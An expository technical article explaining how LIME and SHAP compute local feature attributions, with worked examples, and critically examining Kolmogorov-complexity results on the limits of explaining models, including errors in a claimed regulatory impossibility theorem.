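# LIME and SHAP: what complexity analyses can and cannot guarantee about local explanations

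## How LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Both take a single input, such as one loan applicant's record, and give each feature (income, debt, age) a number showing how far it raised or lowered the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

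LIME and SHAP exist because large models are hard to interpret. A person can see what a small linear model does from its coefficients, but nobody can do that with a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

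Lenders, doctors and regulators would like to rely on such lists for more than spotting bugs. To work out how much more the lists can support, theorists have measured complexity: how many bits an explanation needs, how many times a method has to run the model, how much computing time it takes, and how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Those results are easy to misread without knowing exactly what LIME and SHAP compute.

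### A model one can only query

LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model) treat the model $f$ as a black box. They can only query it, which means choosing an input, running $f$ on it and reading the output. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of one class, so $f$ returns a number.

LIME and SHAP produce local post-hoc explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction of a trained model without changing the model. The explanation is a list of numbers called an attribution. It is based on a surrogate $g$, a simpler function used in place of the model $f$. The fidelity of $g$ is how closely it matches $f$ on a stated set of inputs under a stated measure of error. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe a standard version called neighbourhood fidelity, which is the average squared gap $(g(x')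 - f(x'))^2$ over points $x'$ drawn from some distribution around the explained input $x$. The result depends heavily on that distribution, so calling an explanation "faithful" means little without specifying which distribution was used.

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious attribution to feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. Every attribution is relative to a baseline that someone has to choose. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out that $\beta_i x_i$ implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, which can be arbitrary. In their example, a model uses height, weight and gender. For the same man and the same predictions, gender gets an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes male as 0, and −10 if it codes male as 1.

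LIME and SHAP both pick it by taking features away and watching the output. But most models cannot run on half an input, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, stress, so the explainer has to simulate the removal. The usual device is a mask, a string $z$ of zeros and ones with one entry per feature. A 1 keeps the feature's real value. A 0 replaces it with the value from a baseline $b$, which might be all zeros, the average of the dataset, or another row of the data. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write the resulting input as

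$$x \odot z + b \odot (1 - z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and an age of 41, and the baseline is 50,000, 5,000 and 38. The mask (1, 0, 1) then produces a person of 41 who earns 30,000 and owes 5,000. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ masks. For images, each entry of the mask usually stands for a patch of similar pixels, which the explainer greys out, and for text it stands for a word.

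The person who owes 5,000 does not exist but is at least plausible, while many other hybrids are not. Chen and colleagues note that if the baseline is the dataset average, the replacement value for gender is half male and half female. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, illustrate the problem with two-dimensional data that lie on a ring. Swapping one coordinate of a point on the ring for that of another point usually gives a point off the ring, where there are no training examples and training did not constrain $f$. An attribution therefore depends partly on the model's outputs on inputs that will never occur, and two models that agree on every real input can get different attributions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The developer trains a detector that tells hybrids from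 real records, then builds a model that discriminates on the real records but behaves well on the hybrids, which makes its Shapley values look fair.

### LIME step by step

LIME first represents the input $x$ as a binary mask over components a person can understand, such as words or image patches. Every component is present in $x$, so its mask is all ones. LIME then draws $N$ masks, choosing at random how many components to keep and which ones. For each mask, it builds the altered input and records $f$'s output.

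Each stored answer gets a weight according to how close the altered input is to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then looks for the linear function of the mask, $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$, that makes

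$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

small, with at most $K$ of the weights different from zero. Here $f(z)$ is shorthand for the model's output on the altered input. The limit $K$ is there for the reader's sake, since a list of several hundred weights explains nothing to anyone. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects $K$ of them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen features by least squares. Those weights are the explanation.

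LIME's running time depends on the model and on the number of samples, $N$, but not on the size of the training set. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction of Google's Inception image network took them about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges two limits. If $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the terms the explanation uses. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot convey that. LIME can measure how poorly its explanation fits the samples it drew and report the figure to the user, but that figure applies only to those samples and guarantees nothing about the next prediction.

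For tables of numbers, the public LIME software does something a little different, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out in detail. It cuts the range of each feature into four bins holding equal shares of the data. To make a sample it picks a bin at random for every feature, independently, and draws a value inside the bin from a truncated bell curve. The mask entry is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as $x$ on that feature and 0 otherwise. So an explanation might read "income between 20,000 and 35,000 lowered the score". Because the software samples each feature separately, any correlation between features in the real data disappears from the samples. And because the procedure only looks at which bins $x$ falls into, two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently.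 (With enough samples the coefficients settle down to an explicit formula, which matters later for comparing methods.)

### Shapley values

SHAP begins from a definition, where LIME begins from a procedure. The Shapley value dates from 1953 and belongs to the theory of cooperative games. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Let $v(S)$ be the profit when exactly the group $S$ works. How much of the total should employee $i$ get? The Shapley value is

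$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a group that is already at work. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain the fraction in front of it by having the employees arrive in random order. Each employee is credited with the change in profit on arrival, averaged over all orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

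When we explain a prediction, features take the place of employees, and $v(S)$ becomes the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A model has no such output, so someone has to define it. The simplest definition fills in the missing features from a single baseline. Two far more common definitions average over data.

The interventional value function (many papers say "marginal") keeps the features in $S$ at their values in $x$, draws the others from the data without regard to $x$, and averages the outputs:

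$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. It amounts to using every row of the dataset as a baseline in turn and averaging the results. The conditional value function (or "observational") draws the missing features only from cases that agree with $x$ on the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The interventional and conditional functions coincide if the features are independent. Otherwise, a feature can get zero attribution under one and nonzero attribution under the other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores the second feature, and let the data be (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. Take the input (1, 1). Under the interventional function, fixing $x_2$ does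 not change the average output, and the attributions are 1/2 and 0. Under the conditional function, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$ as well, which raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The attributions are then 1/4 and 1/4, so the feature that the model ignores receives half of the total.

Researchers have long disagreed about which one is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but, because it is hard to compute, approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right definition, because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, and the effect of a cause is found by setting it and leaving the rest alone. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, objects that the interventional version evaluates the model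 at implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical meaning. Chen and colleagues think the conditional version is suited to tracing what information a model draws on, including a protected trait that reaches it through correlated features, and the interventional version to describing the model's function itself.

That seems about right, but for the narrower question of what an attribution reveals about $f$, the interventional version has an advantage. The conditional version mixes facts about the model with facts about the data, and a reader cannot separate them afterwards. The conditional version is also hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues note that if we condition on a height of 5.879 feet, there may be no other person in the dataset to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every feature value of the explained row is unique in the data, the plain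 empirical estimate gives all features the same attribution, whatever the model does. To get around this, practical methods smooth the data or fit an extra model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes the second approach.

Both versions share a property called efficiency. In any order of arrival, the individual changes add up to the change from knowing nothing to knowing everything, because every term in between cancels. Averaging over orders preserves the total, so

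$$\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

SHAP attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the average applicant scores 0.6 and this one scores 0.2, the attributions sum to −0.4. With a single baseline $b$, the total is $f(x) - f(b)$ instead.

SHAP's best-known selling point is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the explainer has fixed how to fill in missing features, only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: it adds up to the prediction (efficiency), it gives nothing to absent features, and it does not lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The theorem does not show that SHAP gives *the* correct attribution, though people often read it that way. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the result depends heavily on how the explainer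 fills in missing features, since different fillings give very different numbers, each the unique solution for its own $v$. The attributions (1/2, 0) and (1/4, 1/4) above both satisfy the theorem.

### KernelSHAP: the same values by regression

The Shapley formula runs over every subset of features, so computing it directly takes a number of evaluations that doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee's way round this was to go back to LIME's regression and ask which weights would make it return Shapley values. Their answer was

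$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features the mask keeps. KernelSHAP fits $g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$ to the values $v(z)$ by least squares with these weights and no penalty for complexity. For the empty mask and the full mask the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means the surrogate must be exactly right on those two masks. So $\phi_0$ equals the value with no features known, and the whole sum equals $f(x)$, which is efficiency again. Over all $2^d$ masks, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

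*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) traces the idea to a 1988 game theory result by Charnes and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the parallel.

LIME gives more weight to masks that keep more of the input, while the Shapley kernel is symmetric and gives the most weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of it. With ten features, a mask that keeps nine of the applicant's values has weight 0.1, and so does a mask that keeps one and replaces the other nine with baseline values. A mask that keeps five has weight 0.0014.

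When $d$ is large, KernelSHAP samples some of the masks instead of running them all, and solves the regression on the sample. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that software can replace the two infinite weights with a large constant such as a million. It also cites proofs that the sampled estimate converges to the true Shapley values and that its bias vanishes as the sample grows. KernelSHAP uses the interventional value function by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods.

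### One example in full

Let $f$ be the logical AND of two features that are each 0 or 1, so it outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. We explain the prediction at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. There are four masks, and each altered input here is the same as its mask.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If feature 1 is added first, $f$ stays at 0, and adding feature 2 then raises it to 1. If feature 2 is added first, the contributions are reversed. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so both attributions are 1/2. They sum to 1, which is $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, and the SHAP surrogate is $g(z) = z_1/2 + z_2/2$.

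We can also fit a line to the same four points by ordinary least squares, with equal weight on each. The slope for feature 1 is the average output where $z_1 = 1$, which is 1/2, minus the average where $z_1 = 0$, which is 0. Both slopes are therefore 1/2 again. The intercept must make the surrogate's average equal the average of $f$, which is 1/4. The slopes contribute an average of 1/2, so the intercept is −1/4.

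| Mask | $f$ | SHAP surrogate | Error | Equal-weight surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Both methods report the attribution (1/2, 1/2), but their surrogates have different errors. The SHAP surrogate is exact on two masks, including (1, 1), the prediction being explained, and off by 1/2 on the other two. The equal-weight surrogate is off by 1/4 on every mask, so it is less accurate at (1, 1), but its largest error is half that of the SHAP surrogate, and so is its mean squared error (1/16 against 1/8). The attribution does not determine the fidelity, so a user who sees only the two attribution values, as in the usual bar chart, cannot tell which surrogate produced them or how far off it is.

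The slopes agree partly because there are only two features. Equal-weight least squares produces the Banzhaf value, another way of sharing credit, which generally differs from the Shapley value when there are more features. Even with two features, weighting by closeness changes the slopes. Suppose a LIME-style kernel halves the weight of a mask for each feature it replaces. The best linear fit then has slopes of 2/3 and an intercept of −4/9. Its error is 1/9 at (1, 1) and 4/9 at (0, 0). This gives a third surrogate for the same prediction, with a different attribution and a different pattern of error. All three surrogates have some error because no linear function fits all four points. Less awkward functions than AND can also leave an error. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of tabular LIME in a simple setting, computes the surrogate's local error and shows that in general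 it stays above zero by a fixed margin.

The OR function, which outputs 1 if either feature is 1, has the same Shapley values as AND, (1/2, 1/2), because whichever feature arrives first gets all the credit. The average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ also gives this pair. All three functions output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline, but when one feature returns to its baseline value, AND drops to 0, OR stays at 1 and the average falls to 1/2. An applicant therefore could not learn from the attribution what would happen if one of the two features changed.

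### How local is "local"?

LIME and SHAP are both described as local. SHAP is local in the sense that it explains a single prediction, not in the sense that it describes the model's behaviour near that input. To explain the prediction, it averages $f$ over inputs from the whole population, many of them far from $x$.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested whether local explanations give a feature more weight where small changes to it affect the output. Their model outputs $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, so $x_1$ acts only as a switch at zero. They hold $x_2$ at 2 and vary $x_1$. Near zero, a small increase in $x_1$ can flip the output from −4 to 8, but far from zero it has no effect. If the features are independent standard normal variables, SHAP gives $x_1$ an interventional Shapley value of 3.75 whenever it is positive and −3.75 whenever it is negative, so the switch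 gets no more weight close to the threshold. In their experiment, the weight tabular LIME gave $x_1$ was also flat on each side of the threshold.

LIME fails here even though it weights samples by closeness, because tabular LIME measures closeness by counting the features on which the sample and the input fall in different bins, and its default setting gives this count little effect. Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight as $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the count, and the default is $\nu^2 = 0.75d$, where $d$ is the number of features. A sample that falls in a different bin on every feature has $m = d$ and therefore gets the weight $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, however many features there are, while a sample that matches on every feature gets 1. The software also draws many more distant samples than near ones.

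Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a remedy, Neighbourhood SHAP, which draws the replacement values mostly from data points close to $x$. In the switch example, its attribution to feature 1 shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero, as one would hope. Its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average over the neighbourhood, so they explain the prediction relative to nearby points rather than the whole population. At a point where the model's output is above the population average but lower than at every nearby point, SHAP gives a positive value and Neighbourhood SHAP a negative one. Both are correct because they use different baselines. Fitting a straight line in a small region around $x$ can also mislead. In the same experiment, such a fit gave feature 2 a clearly positive attribution for $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0, where that feature lowers the output.

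### Four kinds of guarantee

A theorem about LIME or SHAP may not answer the reader's question, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of guarantee. An existence guarantee is a proof that some explanation of a given size and error exists, whether or not any method finds it. An estimation guarantee is a proof that a method's output is close to its target quantity, as when KernelSHAP's estimates for AND converge to 1/2 and 1/2. A fidelity guarantee is a proof that the explanation matches $f$ within a stated error on a stated region, such as an error of at most 1/4 on all four masks. An inference guarantee is a proof that a reader can conclude something about $f$ beyond the explained prediction. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise in terms of which candidate functions the explanation rules out.

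## Why a simpler stand-in must differ from the model somewhere

The linear surrogates for AND all left some error, but a small decision tree would match AND exactly. To determine whether any much simpler surrogate could match a large model, we need a measure of simplicity that does not favour linear functions, trees or any other format. The usual choice is the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

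### Bits in the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $g$, written $K(g)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $g(x)$ for every input $x$ without calling the black-box model $f$. A rule such as "approve if income exceeds 30,000" has a very short program. A long table of outputs chosen by coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the table.

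The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Attaching a Python program to a Python interpreter written in C gives a C program that does the same thing. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. For a function as small as AND, this constant is far larger than the program itself, so $K$ is informative only about large functions. The language must also be fixed before the model is chosen, because a language with one lender's credit model built in as a command would give that model a length of a few bits.

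No program can compute $K$. Suppose a million-bit program returned $K$ for any truth table (the complete list of a function's outputs). A slightly longer program could go through all truth tables in order, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a billion, and output that table's entry for $x$. This second program would compute a function of complexity over a billion in little more than a million bits, a contradiction.

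Any program that computes $g$ gives an upper bound on its complexity, so a developer can prove that a model is simple by producing a short program for it. For a neural network, the weights and the code that runs them give such a bound. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* uses standard compression software as a substitute for $K$ in experiments on lossy compression. Lower bounds are harder to prove. A theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that any fixed, sound set of axioms has a ceiling, and nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular model's complexity exceeds it.

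### Error against length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. An explanation of $f$ is a function $g$ with the same inputs and outputs, and it counts as interpretable if $K(g)$ is at most some limit $k$. There are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ such functions, because there are only that many programs of up to $k$ bits. The error $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ can be the worst case, meaning the largest gap between $f$ and $g$ on any input, or the expected gap over some distribution of inputs. Two quantities then describe how explainable $f$ is:

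$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g), \qquad \kappa_f(\delta) = \min\{k : \text{some } g \text{ with } K(g)\le k \text{ has } \mathcal{E}(f,g)\le\delta\}.$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the least error achievable with $k$ bits, and $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the fewest bits that bring the error down to $\delta$. Each determines the other, since $\varepsilon_f(k)\le\delta$ exactly when $k\ge\kappa_f(\delta)$. Both describe the best possible program, so an upper bound on either guarantees only that a program meeting that bound exists.

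A scoring model might multiply each of ten features by a coefficient and add up the results. Suppose the features and coefficients all lie between 0 and 1, and each coefficient has 1,000 random decimal digits. A random digit takes about 3.3 bits to store, so $K(f)$ is roughly 33,000 bits. If every coefficient is rounded to three decimals, the model needs about 100 bits, plus a short fixed program that does the multiplying and adding. Rounding changes each coefficient by at most 0.0005, so the score changes by at most 0.005. Therefore $\kappa_f(0)$ is about 33,000 bits, while $\kappa_f(0.005)$ is at most about 100 bits plus the length of the fixed program.

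### At least one wrong input

Rao's "complexity gap theorem" concerns an explanation $g$ that is simpler than the model, meaning $K(g) < K(f)$. There must then be at least one input $x$ with $g(x)\neq f(x)$. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose $g(x)=f(x)$ for every input $x$.
2. Then the shortest program for $g$ also computes $f$.
3. So $K(f)\le K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

Rao requires $g$ to be shorter by some constant, but the proof does not need this. The same three-line proof works if we replace program length with the number of nodes in the smallest decision tree, or with any other measure of size that depends only on the function, not on how it is written down.

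This theorem is easy to prove but weak, since it guarantees only that a simpler stand-in differs from the model on at least one input. Suppose a lender asks applicants 1,000 yes/no questions, picks one sequence of answers by tossing a coin 1,000 times, and rejects only applicants who give that sequence. The model's complexity is about 1,000 bits, because anyone with a program for it could recover the sequence by trying every possible set of answers. The explanation "approve everyone" takes a few bits and is wrong on one input out of $2^{1000}$. It is an excellent explanation for most purposes, but a poor one for an auditor looking for a hidden trigger, who cares about exactly that input.

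If expected error is measured over a distribution in which the rejected sequence never occurs, "approve everyone" has zero expected error. Rao states that zero error always requires $K(f)$ bits, whether the error is expected or worst-case, but this example shows that the claim is false for expected error. A model's complexity depends on its behaviour on all inputs, including those nobody will submit, such as the hybrids that LIME and SHAP create.

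The theorem also gives no useful bound on the size of the error. For $k$ below $K(f)$, Rao's lower bound on $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the smallest distance between a correct output and any other possible output. If the outputs are class labels and a wrong label counts as an error of 1, the bound is 1. This is a bound on the worst-case error, so it means only that there is a mistake somewhere. (For the lender, the expected error over all answer sequences is $2^{-1000}$.) If the outputs are continuous, as with the class probabilities that LIME and SHAP usually explain, other possible outputs lie arbitrarily close to the correct one, so the bound is zero.

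### Does the gap theorem make explanation rules impossible?

Rao uses this bound to argue for a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error all at once. The proof assumes a limit on how many bits a person can absorb and considers a model whose complexity is far above that limit. Every interpretable explanation of the model then has an error at least as large as the smallest possible change in the model's output. Rao asserts that, for sufficiently complex models, this smallest change exceeds whatever error counts as negligible.

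That last step fails because the smallest possible change in output depends on the scale of the outputs, not the model's complexity. For a score between 0 and 1, it is zero for every model. The ten-coefficient model is a counterexample, since its complexity can grow without limit while a short explanation stays just as accurate. If we give each coefficient a million random digits instead of a thousand, $K(f)$ rises to about 33 million bits, but the rounded version still takes about 100 bits and is still within 0.005.

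A model more complex than a person can absorb still has no interpretable stand-in that matches it on every input. As Rao points out, a law that demanded perfect explanations of every model could not be met for such a model. Existing law mostly requires something looser. Rao's main example is Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. Rao tentatively suggests that this requirement may conflict with keeping the system accurate. But helping a user interpret an output does not require a short function that reproduces the model everywhere, so the gap theorem does not apply to Article 13.

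Rao makes a more modest observation that does hold up. If a rule requires an explanation of at most $k$ bits with error at most $\delta$, then by the definition of $\kappa_f$, nobody can comply for a model with $\kappa_f(\delta) > k$. Rao sensibly recommends that regulators assess whether such a requirement is feasible before imposing it, but in general only feasibility can be proved. A developer can prove it by producing an explanation that meets the requirement. Proving infeasibility requires a lower bound on $\kappa_f(\delta)$. Since $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is never more than $K(f)$, that would also be a lower bound on $K(f)$, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of large lower bounds on $K(f)$.

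### Functions with no short explanation

A stronger result would need models for which every short explanation has a large error. Rao's candidates are random functions of $n$ binary features, where a fair coin decides each of the $2^n$ binary outputs. Rao claims that, with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$, every explanation of up to about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of all inputs.

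The claim can't be right for 20 features, where the truth table has 1,048,576 entries and the claim covers explanations of up to roughly 1,048,556 bits. An explanation can store the first three quarters of the table, which takes 786,432 bits, plus one bit recording whether 0 or 1 is more common in the last quarter. It answers correctly on every stored entry and gives the more common output on the rest, so it is wrong on at most half of the last quarter, or one eighth of all inputs. A short fixed program does the lookup, and more than 260,000 bits remain for it. This construction works for every function, random or not.

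The mistake is in a union bound, a standard step that adds up the chances of many separate events. Rao first fixes one explanation $g$ and asks how likely it is to agree with a random $f$ on at least three quarters of inputs. The answer, at most $e^{-2^n/8}$, is correct. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of up to $k$ bits, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most

$$2^{k+1}\cdot e^{-2^n/8} \approx 2^{\,k+1-0.18\cdot 2^n}.$$

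The bound on the probability is useful only while $k$ stays below about $0.18\cdot 2^n$. Rao takes $k$ close to $2^n$ and says that the second factor on the left still dominates, but the exponent on the right is then about $0.82\cdot 2^n$, which puts the bound far above 1. For 20 features, the argument therefore covers explanations of up to about 189,000 bits, not a million.

A more careful count gives almost the same figure and shows that it can't be improved much. Information theorists have long studied how many bits it takes to store data when some errors are acceptable, a subject called rate-distortion theory. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, define the same two functions as Rao for individual strings of bits, and a truth table is such a string. They measure error by the share of positions in which two strings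 differ. The number of strings of length $N$ that differ from a given one in at most a share $\delta$ of positions is about $2^{N h(\delta)}$, where

$$h(\delta) = \delta\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + (1-\delta)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

Each explanation is therefore accurate enough for only about $2^{N h(\delta)}$ of the $2^N$ possible truth tables. Covering nearly all the tables takes about $2^{N(1-h(\delta))}$ explanations, and distinguishing that many takes about $N(1-h(\delta))$ bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that sets of this kind can cover all the tables with very little overlap, so about that many bits are enough. For $\delta = 1/4$, this is $0.189N$ bits, close to the $0.18N$ that the union bound supports.

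| Share of inputs wrong | Store part of the table, guess the rest | Fewest bits for nearly all functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1/20 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1/8 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The last two columns give the number of bits as a share of the full truth table, ignoring small terms. "Store part of the table" is the scheme described above, with the stored part adjusted to the allowed error.

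Rao's theorem is wrong by a factor of about five, but the required length of an explanation still doubles with every added feature, and a random function of 100 features has no accurate explanation that anyone could write down. The regulatory claim is therefore true if it means only that some conceivable models have no short and accurate explanation.

A real model with many features cannot resemble these functions everywhere. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, note that a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. Any model that fits into 56 billion bits has an exact explanation of about that length, namely itself. But a typical random function of 39 binary features needs over 100 billion bits even for an explanation that is wrong a quarter of the time. So no model of that size with 39 or more binary features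 behaves like a typical random function over its whole input space. Rao suggests that complex systems may behave like random functions in certain regions of their input space, and the bit counts are consistent with this if the regions are small enough.

$K(f)$ alone does not determine how quickly the error falls as explanations get longer. A random function of ten yes-or-no features has a truth table of 1,024 entries and a complexity of about 1,000 bits, roughly the same as the lender that rejects one sequence of answers. An explanation of a few bits describes the lender almost perfectly. For the random function, any explanation shorter than about 180 bits, ignoring the constant that depends on the choice of language, is almost certainly wrong on more than a quarter of inputs. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove more generally that the curve of error against length for an individual string can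 take almost any shape within a large family.

### Short programs that LIME and SHAP cannot explain

Rao treats $K(g)$ as the least mental effort needed to understand $g$. That is a strong assumption, and it fits LIME and SHAP badly.

The parity function works like a hallway light with several switches, where flipping any switch turns the light on or off. It outputs 1 if an odd number of features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Its Python code, `sum(x)%2`, is eight characters long however many features there are. If the number of features $d$ is even, parity outputs 0 both when every feature is 1 and when every feature is 0. The SHAP attributions for the all-ones input, with all zeros as the baseline, must therefore sum to 0. They must also be equal, because parity treats all features alike. So every feature gets an attribution of exactly zero, although changing any one of them would flip the output.

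Fitting a line with equal weight on every mask also gives slopes of zero, because the average output is 1/2 whether a feature is present or absent. The LIME-style kernel from the AND example, which halves a mask's weight for each feature it replaces, gives each feature a slope of $(-1/3)^{d-1}$, which is only about −0.00005 with ten features. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same SHAP attributions as parity.

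However it is fitted, a linear surrogate for parity on $d \ge 2$ features has an average absolute error of at least 1/2 over the $2^d$ masks, so it can do no better than always answering 1/2. Suppose we add a function's outputs on masks with an even number of ones and subtract its outputs on the rest. The total is zero for any linear surrogate because the terms cancel, but it is $-2^{d-1}$ for parity, which outputs 1 only on masks with an odd number of ones. The surrogate's absolute errors must therefore add up to at least $2^{d-1}$, which is an average of at least 1/2 per mask.

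Consider the earlier ten-coefficient model, which has 33,000 bits. For the input where every feature is 1, with all zeros as the baseline, SHAP's attributions are exactly the ten coefficients, and so are the slopes of a least-squares fit, as long as the software keeps all the digits. The surrogate has no error on any mask. LIME would also recover the coefficients if it could use all ten features. A list of ten numbers explains this model completely, although we learn nothing from such a list about parity, which is hundreds of times less complex when measured in bits.

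Allowing a small error removes some of the oddity, since the rounded coefficients take only about 100 bits. But it doesn't help with parity, which already had a short program. The oddity remains there because $K$ allows an explanation to be any program, while LIME and SHAP can only offer weighted sums. Rao's definition of a feasible regulation includes a class of acceptable explanations, and $\kappa_f$ then counts bits within that class, which makes it a better measure for LIME and SHAP. If that class is linear functions, no number of bits brings the average error on parity below 1/2.

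$K$ also does not measure running time. A program that contains a model's training data and code, and reruns the training before answering, may be much shorter than the trained weights, but it would not be a simpler account of the model.

### Good performance, hard tasks and complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang assume that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, but not that every short explanation is interpretable. This is enough for an impossibility result, because if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. To show that length matters, they estimate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the language model's 56 billion bits would take 14 years.

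Their result concerns models that output probabilities, as language models do. Let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to output $y$ on input $x$. An explanation $e_x$ of the model's behaviour on $x$ is "completely faithful" if a fixed interpreter program can use it to calculate $Q(y\mid x)$ for every $y$, as precisely as anyone likes. The model's own code and weights meet this definition, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, so complete faithfulness does not make something an explanation in the everyday sense. Write $\ell(e_x)$ for the explanation's length in bits and $K(y\mid x)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. (Suzuki and Wang use a slightly different version of Kolmogorov complexity, which makes no difference here.) They prove that

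$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + \ell(e_x) + 2\log_2(\ell(e_x)+1) \;\ge\; K(y\mid x) - c,$$

where the constant $c$ does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

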